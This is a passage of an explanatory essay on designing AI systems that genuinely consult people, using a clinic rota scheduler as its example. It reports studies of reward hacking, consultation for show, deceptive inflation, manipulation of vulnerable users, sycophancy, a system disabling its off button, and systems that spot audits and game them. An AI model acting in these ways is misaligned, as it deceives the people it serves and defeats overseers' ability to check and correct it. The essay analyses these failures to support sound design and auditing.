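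Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent of the time with one that earned an extra reward for empowerment. They reported more control over the lander with the second copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

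If the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover without landing, since the craft could no longer go anywhere once it landed. A clinic system with the same fault would keep the rota in draft, because nobody can change their requests after it is published.

Exact empowerment is slow to compute. A nurse who can make one of five requests on each of ten days has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of requests. Du and colleagues instead measured how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random runs. This is fast, but the variation can come from noise rather than influence. A system that shuffled the holidays at random after every request would produce plenty of variation but give the staff no influence.

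Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained a neural network to estimate how much a person's actions reveal about later states. They tested an assistant based on this estimate in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the partner's reward, and 5 with one that used the method of Du and colleagues. The new assistant also did best in the other two kitchens, but they did not test it with real people.

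Their measure, effective empowerment, uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour. This makes it easier to estimate, but it changes what the measure rewards. A nurse who always asks for 27 December has an effective empowerment of 0, even if the system would have granted any other day.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment over a long horizon guarantees people at least a certain average reward. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is a poor description of a clinic. If we simply count states, choosing one of eight colour schemes for the rota is worth 3 bits, while choosing between Christmas and New Year is worth 1. People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which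 limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that protected the couple's options could get in the way of what they want most.

### Assistants that stop at the decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid much of the computation by training a language-model coding assistant to write only what is predictable. They use a language model to judge how likely each continuation in existing programs is, and train the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose likelihood stays above a threshold. The assistant then stops, ideally where the programmer has a real decision to make.

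In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's. Its suggestions were also fewer, about 208 per person against 333, and roughly half as long. People may simply have preferred fewer interruptions. But in tests with a simulated programmer, the trained assistants led to more correct programs than untrained ones with even shorter length limits, so brevity probably isn't the whole explanation. A rota system built on this idea would fill in the undisputed shifts and leave the contested days to the staff.

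Ordinary training on people's ratings may instead encourage replies that disempower them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like, on 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies. One example is a direct answer to a question of values that users should perhaps decide for themselves. The model sometimes scored these replies higher than alternatives that carried no risk of disempowerment, possibly because people like them in the short term. The paper recommends adding empowerment to the training signal.

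But someone who asks for a ruling has also made a choice. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, handles this better in its exercises on learning. The simulated user asks for guidance but not the answer, so an assistant that withholds it follows the user's wishes.

### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals the person could attain:

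power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. If ζ is 2, a nurse who can choose between two certain days has a power of log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each between a different pair of days, she can get any of four days with a probability of ½. Her power is then log₂(4 × (½)²), or 0 bits.

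This measure also allows for mistakes. Let β be how reliably a person picks the option they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show that the best number of options is then about

(*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β and ζ both at 2, this is about 6. A list of six days gives the nurse 1.09 bits, while lists of two and 20 days give her about 0.63 and 0.65 bits. Plain empowerment, however, is always higher for the longer list. The new measure can also give a system a reason to check before it acts. In one example, where people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and delay does little harm, the system does best by asking for confirmation once.

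In Heitzig and Potham's only learning experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

The same objective could have worse effects. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a system might disable the button that destroys it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the system's help. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. At the clinic, it could falsely tell each nurse that the others are happy to swap shifts, leading them to offer swaps they otherwise wouldn't. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the approach with real people.

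### People who would rather not choose

All of these measures count an extra usable option as a gain, but a sizeable minority in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues would pay not to choose. The limit on menu size doesn't solve this problem, because the limit depends on how often people make mistakes, and someone who chooses accurately can still hate choosing.

A default helps more. Suppose the system gives a nurse 27 December unless she asks for 2 January. She still has 1 bit of empowerment, since she can get either day, but she doesn't have to do anything. This fits Avery's finding that the opportunity to speak affects people's sense of fairness more than speaking does. Effective empowerment doesn't capture the value of having the option, because it falls to 0 if she never uses it.

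Empowerment also leaves out standing, which can make people value a say even when it comes too late to affect the decision. It does not reflect who decides in a person's place, either. If a coin or a colleague picks the nurse's day without regard to her wishes, her empowerment is 0 in both cases, though people on average mind another person's choice more than a coin's. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable measure of whether people's answers affect the decision, but a poor substitute for *d*, the value they place on the procedure. It is measured in bits, and the designer still has to decide how much rota quality to give up for each bit.

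### Whose choices count

Increasing one person's influence can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's AI assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. They generated 400 small grid worlds in which an assistant helped one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

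The highest and lowest figures both come from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost out in 96 per cent of worlds when the assistant inferred the user's goal, and in 27 per cent when it maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 worlds where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

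Adding up people's empowerment can also favour giving one person all the influence. Suppose Ana and Bo both want Christmas Day off, and only one can have it. If Ana alone decides, she has 1 bit of empowerment and Bo has 0. If each can claim the day and a coin toss settles rival claims, each has only an even chance of getting it when the other also claims it. Each then has about 0.32 bits, for a total of 0.64, so a system that maximises the sum would let Ana decide.

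Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power instead of using a simple sum. A parameter ξ sets how much extra weight these people get. If ξ is 1, no gain to one colleague who already has a choice between two options can make up for taking away another person's last such choice. To protect each of the clinic's 50 staff against the combined gains of the other 49, ξ has to be at least log₂ 50, or about 5.6. The system would then refuse to take away a receptionist's last choice between two days, even if that let all 49 colleagues pick freely from the whole calendar. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

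## Learning process preferences from people, and how a system can fake them

Empowerment measures whether staff have influence, but not how much they value being asked. A designer has to learn that value, *d*, from people, but the most common kind of data can't reveal it.

Suppose the clinic shows staff pairs of finished rotas and asks which they prefer. Methods that learn a reward from such answers usually assume that people pick the better option more often when it is better by a wider margin:

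share who prefer *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(value of *A* − value of *B*))

Let rota A be worth 10 and rota B 8, and suppose the system consulted staff before writing either. Two reward models, which a learning method has fitted to people's choices, agree about the rotas but not about consultation:

| | Model with *d* = 0 | Model with *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rota A after consultation | 10 | 13 |
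| Rota B after consultation | 8 | 11 |
| Predicted share who prefer A | 88% | 88% |
| Rota A without consultation | 10 | 10 |
| Best plan if asking would delay the system so long that only B is possible | Publish A without asking | Ask, then publish B |

The two models fit the data equally well because *d* raises the value of both rotas by the same amount and cancels out. More comparisons of this kind would not help tell the models apart, even though the two recommend opposite behaviour.

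The data can also mislead when people don't know which rotas followed a consultation. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed judges who see only part of what a system did and guess the rest. They proved that such judges' choices leave some values undetermined, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of how the judges guess. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so comparisons of logs can't show how much the user minds the suppression. Similarly, a finished rota doesn't show whether anyone was consulted, so comparisons of rotas alone can't show how much people value consultation.

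Staff may guess that the system consulted people before writing a rota that fits well. Suppose a nurse with a *d* of 3 thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the system consulted people before writing A and a 20 per cent chance that it did so before writing B. She then adds 2.7 points to A and 0.6 to B. A designer who assumes that her choices reflect only the rotas themselves will attribute the extra 2.1 points to rota A, and the system will learn to write rotas that look as if people were consulted.

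### Same rota, different route

To learn *d*, a designer can show people two trajectories that end in the same rota, one with consultation and one without. The value of the rota now cancels out instead. If 57 per cent of answers favour the trajectory with consultation, the formula gives

*d* = ln(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 0.28

This is 14 per cent of the 2-point difference between rotas A and B, about the size of the procedure's effect in the Swedish experiments. Because the preference is so small, the designer needs about 200 comparisons to tell 57 per cent from an even split with reasonable confidence, but only about seven to establish that most people prefer A to B.

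*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the value of every trajectory up to a constant, provided people make errors in exactly the way the formula assumes. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Comparisons determine less if people never make errors, because everyone who values consultation at all would then choose it every time, and the designer would learn that *d* is positive but not how large it is. The figure of 0.28 therefore depends on how people are assumed to make errors, and it is too low if staff answer more carelessly when two rotas are identical.

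The two-step method from the experiments on choosing measures the size of the preference more directly. The designer first finds two rotas that a nurse likes equally, then adds consultation to one of them and makes that rota worse, perhaps by adding late shifts, until she likes them equally again. The late shifts she accepts show how much she values being consulted, and this value can be negative. Freundt and colleagues suggest that the principle works for any options about which people have well-defined preferences. But they warn that the value of choosing may depend heavily on context, so the clinic can't reuse a value measured in an experiment with lotteries.

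The trajectories also have to be complete. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues helped establish comparisons of behaviour as a way to train AI systems. People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots or video games and picked the better one, and the system learned a reward from their choices. Such clips show what a system does along the way, which a designer needs to see to learn a process preference. But a clip usually stops before the end, so viewers have to imagine the rest. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models their choices as depending on the rewards in the clip plus the value they expect afterwards.

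A nurse may prefer the clip in which the system sends a questionnaire only because she expects asking to produce a better rota. The designer would then count the instrumental value of asking as part of *d*. Showing her the finished rota removes her expectations about this year's rota but not about next year's, so the designer should also state in the question that the procedure for future rotas is already settled.

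### What the judges see

Developers of language models often collect judgements of finished answers, usually by showing an annotator a prompt and two candidate responses and asking them to pick one. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements during this task. The annotators re-read a response in roughly half of the trials but rarely went back to the prompt. Closer reading would not have helped them judge the process, because finished responses don't show how a system arrived at them.

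AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, leave a longer record. In *OSReward* (2026), annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, but judged only whether the agent had completed its task on a computer. Reading such records is slow. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 minutes per trajectory for one set of tasks and 30 for another. At 20 minutes per trajectory, comparing 200 pairs would take more than 130 hours.

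Annotators for *PADMÉ* (2026) compare two conversations on one named criterion and ignore everything else, so an agent that fails the task can still win the comparison. This is a good way to find out which agent consulted people better, but it doesn't show how much worse a result people would accept in exchange for better consultation.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, came closer to measuring how much people value the process. They tested 24 language models as ride-booking agents on 58 tasks in Chinese. People then read pairs of conversations in which both agents had succeeded at the same task, and said which agent was more efficient. From 320 such judgements, Han and colleagues estimated how much less efficient an agent seemed with each extra message to the user and each extra tool call, such as a search for nearby addresses. They counted as extra only those beyond the number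 that a human agent typically needed.

Each unnecessary message lowered an agent's score by about twice as much as an unnecessary tool call. The estimates predicted 90.6 per cent of new judgements correctly when the conversations differed in the number of messages. When they differed only in tool calls, the predictions were no better than chance, and the annotators agreed with each other least.

These annotators were judging efficiency, so they had no reason to credit an agent for showing respect. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid a process term that grows with every question. For example, a nurse may welcome one question about Christmas but be annoyed by the fifth.

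### When steps are only a means

In research on language models, a "process reward" is usually a reward for each step of a model's work, such as each line of a calculation. Process supervision uses these rewards, while outcome supervision rewards the final answer. A process reward in this sense differs from a process term because developers generally value good steps as a means to correct answers.

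*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that rewarding final answers produced correct answers efficiently, but that sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or an approximation of that feedback. It also noted that the steps may matter in themselves in fields such as education. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a model that scored steps was better at picking the best of 500 solutions than models that scored only outcomes, regardless of the amount of training data.

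In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from step scores, provided that the data cover the relevant situations. Learning from outcomes may need more data, but the amount grows only polynomially with the number of steps. They also proved that a step's advantage can serve as its reward. The advantage is the expected return from taking the step minus the expected return from carrying on as usual.

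Such a reward leaves out whatever a nurse gains from being asked. In the earlier example, asking her which day she wanted beat guessing only while the system guessed correctly less than 95 per cent of the time. Above that accuracy, the advantage of asking is negative for a system that usually publishes without asking, so the reward becomes a penalty for asking, even if she values being asked as much as ever.

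*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge of reasoning steps without any step labels. The judge earns reward only for predicting whether the final answer is correct, and it learns to check the steps because doing so improves its predictions. At the clinic, a judge trained this way would rate consultation highly only if it led to better rotas.

### Rewarding steps, rewarding results

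Developers have good reason to check a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for matching the correct answer is the same whether a model derives the answer or guesses and checks, and conjectures that this encourages models to take shortcuts. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding checks of the reasoning to a reward for correct answers raised first-attempt success by 4 to 5 per cent on problems that went beyond the training data.

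Rewarding steps can also improve answers without improving the reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small language model on school mathematics. It solved 63.7 per cent of the test problems when they rewarded only steps and 53.8 per cent when they rewarded only final answers. But in a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was logically valid for 22 per cent with step rewards and 40 per cent with answer rewards. The paper's abstract reports the opposite. A step earned its reward if its number matched one in a reference solution, and the model seems to have learned to produce the right numbers without connecting them logically.

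With more freedom, systems often find ways to collect rewards for steps without finishing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes web agents that earn a reward for each field they fill in, so they keep filling in fields and never submit the form. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned reward for its critiques repeated the same ones, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model did the opposite and learned to stop after a single reasoning step.

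Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, studied a model as it learned to edit film trailers. Another AI model scored each step, and these scores had a fixed weight in training. At first the scores led the editing model to use its tools better and look at more of the footage. Later it reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls, so its process reward kept rising while it completed fewer tasks.

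Zhao and colleagues then reduced the weight on steps to zero partway through training. The overall score rose to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone. On the longest tasks, which involved sound and transitions, it rose from 0.201 to 0.293. This remedy is sensible when good steps matter only because they help a model learn the task. But if the clinic's staff value being asked for its own sake, removing the process term would mean the system is no longer rewarded for asking them.

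*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that compares steps only among solutions with the same outcome, because step scores can favour fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. A similar remedy would suit the clinic better. It would use the process score only to break ties between equally good rotas, though staff who would accept a slightly worse rota to be consulted would lose out.

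### Consultation for show

Measuring *d* takes a lot of work, so a designer may instead reward the system for how fairly staff say it treated them. The system would then gain reward by asking staff questions and ignoring the answers, because people find a procedure fairer when they have had a say, even if the decision was already final.

Suppose real consultation is worth 1 to a nurse and an unread questionnaire is worth 0. She can't tell which kind she has received, so she values a questionnaire at *p*, the chance she gives that someone will consider her reply. Reading the replies and acting on them costs the system 0.2 in delay. If its predictions are already so good that the replies barely improve the rota, its returns from consultation are

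- real consultation: *p* − 0.2
- empty consultation: *p*

Empty consultation scores higher than real consultation whatever the value of *p*. If staff become more suspicious, the system has less incentive to send questionnaires but no more incentive to read the replies.

Lang and colleagues call this kind of behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the system increases people's overestimate of how well it is doing and gets more reward as a result. In overjustification, the system puts too much effort into correcting an underestimate. For example, it might delay the rota to write each nurse a ten-page account of how it weighed her request. Lang and colleagues proved that if people always see the same thing when the system does the same thing, a system that chooses a worse policy because it looks better must show at least one of these two faults.

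The psychologist Ronald Cohen warned that people in authority can offer the appearance of justice instead of justice itself. But inviting comments that can't change a decision can still be honest. The clinic can publish a rota, announce that it is final and invite comments, and some staff will value the chance to speak. The clinic would be deceiving them if it let them think their comments could still change the rota.

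People do object when they can see how little their voice counts. Kim, John and colleagues (*Procedural Justice and the Risks of Consumer Voting*, 2019) asked 405 people how satisfied they would be with the National Football League depending on how the Super Bowl's best player was chosen. A panel of journalists either decided alone, ran a separate opinion poll of fans, or shared the decision with a fan vote.

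| Fans' role | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Their vote counts for 10% | 4.03 |
| Their vote counts for 40% | 4.81 |
| None | 5.47 |
| An opinion poll, with no stated effect | 5.68 |
| Their vote counts for 100% | 6.49 |

People were less satisfied when they were told their vote had a weight of 40 per cent than when they had no vote or answered a poll that might have counted for nothing. A system rewarded for satisfaction would therefore earn more reward by running a vague survey than by giving staff a real but limited vote and telling them its weight.

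### Training for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. In a clinic with 50 staff, 2 per cent is one person, so the average rating would look excellent even if the system manipulated that person.

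A milder form of the problem is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models that, in 48 per cent of cases, took the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that was. A sycophantic rota system could tell Ana and Bo separately that each has the stronger claim to Christmas Day. Both might rate the consultation highly until they learned what the other had been told. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

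Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases it when flattering answers are over-represented among the answers the reward model scores highly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Both could be right, because later training can strengthen a habit a model already has. But if the habit starts early, removing ratings from the clinic's reward won't by itself make the system honest about whose views count.

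### Changing an answer and running the system again

Since ratings can't distinguish real from empty consultation, the clinic could test the system directly. An auditor saves a copy of the system when the last reply arrives, changes one nurse's answer from 27 December to 2 January, and lets the copy finish the rota. If her days off stay the same whatever date the auditor enters, her answer had no influence. This test catches a system that stores replies unread or sends the questionnaire after it has settled the rota.

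The auditor should first run the copy several times with the original answers, because a system that makes random choices may produce different rotas anyway. If a nurse's days change in 10 per cent of these runs and in 60 per cent of the runs with her answer altered, her answer probably accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points. The auditor should also check whether the changes match what she asked for, because a system that punished staff for asking for Christmas off would respond to their answers too.

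An auditor who changes only one answer at a time can miss real influence. If 30 staff vote for an early start and 20 for a late one, changing any one vote doesn't change the result, even though the votes together decide it. So the auditor also has to change answers in groups. A request may also fail because a colleague has a stronger claim, so the auditor should test whether it would succeed if that colleague withdrew.

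The audit also misses what happens before the nurse replies. The system could talk her out of asking for Christmas and still let her answer determine her days off. The audit doesn't cover a manager rewriting the rota afterwards either. A capable system might recognise an altered answer, for example because it contradicts a message on file, and respond to it only because it detects a likely test.

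### Paying for influence

The designer could go further and reward the system for answers that make a difference, most simply by counting how many replies change the draft rota. But the system can raise this count by making the draft worse. Suppose only 5 of the 50 replies change a good draft, because it already grants most wishes, while 40 change a draft that ignores everything on file. Both drafts could lead to the same final rota, but the system would earn eight times the reward for the bad one.

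Counting changes in the audit instead avoids this problem, because the auditor compares final rotas with each other and not with a draft. But the system then scores highest when every altered answer changes the rota, so it might give Christmas off to whoever asks, even if a colleague has worked the last three. Requiring a modest minimum level of influence is therefore safer than using a reward that keeps rising with influence, though it still doesn't account for staff who would rather not be asked.

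Rewarding the system when people's input influences its decisions also makes the audit part of its training. The system can then learn what auditors look for, so a good result becomes weaker evidence that it uses people's input. The clinic should keep at least some of its tests out of training and vary them.

### Rules the system can't trade away

The clinic can enforce a hard procedural rule, such as "never publish until everyone has had a week to reply", without relying on anyone's rating. It can check compliance against a message log that the system can't edit, or build the rule into the booking software so that publishing early is impossible. But the system can still follow the rule and ignore the replies, by waiting a week and then publishing the rota it had already chosen.

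Rules can also make a system hard to train. *What Broke & Why* warns that an agent rewarded only for completing the whole task learns little at the beginning, when every attempt fails. It recommends rewarding structure and safety from the start, even in failed attempts, and rewarding extras such as efficiency only when the agent reaches its goal. Even before the clinic's system learns to write good rotas, it could earn credit for waiting a week, as long as it can earn that credit only once.

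A rule also creates expectations. Kim and colleagues found that people who get a vote infer promises that nobody made, such as that they will get a vote next time and that the organisation won't override the result. Breaking these promises can leave people more dissatisfied than never offering a vote. But they accept an override if they find the winning option unacceptable. This is another reason for the clinic to state any exception for emergencies in advance.

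A clinic can use the rule to make sure that the system consults staff, and the audit to check that their answers affect the rota. It can still collect fairness ratings, as long as they don't count toward the system's reward. If staff rate the consultation highly in a year when none of the answers altered in the audit changed the rota, the manager should find out what staff think happened to their replies.
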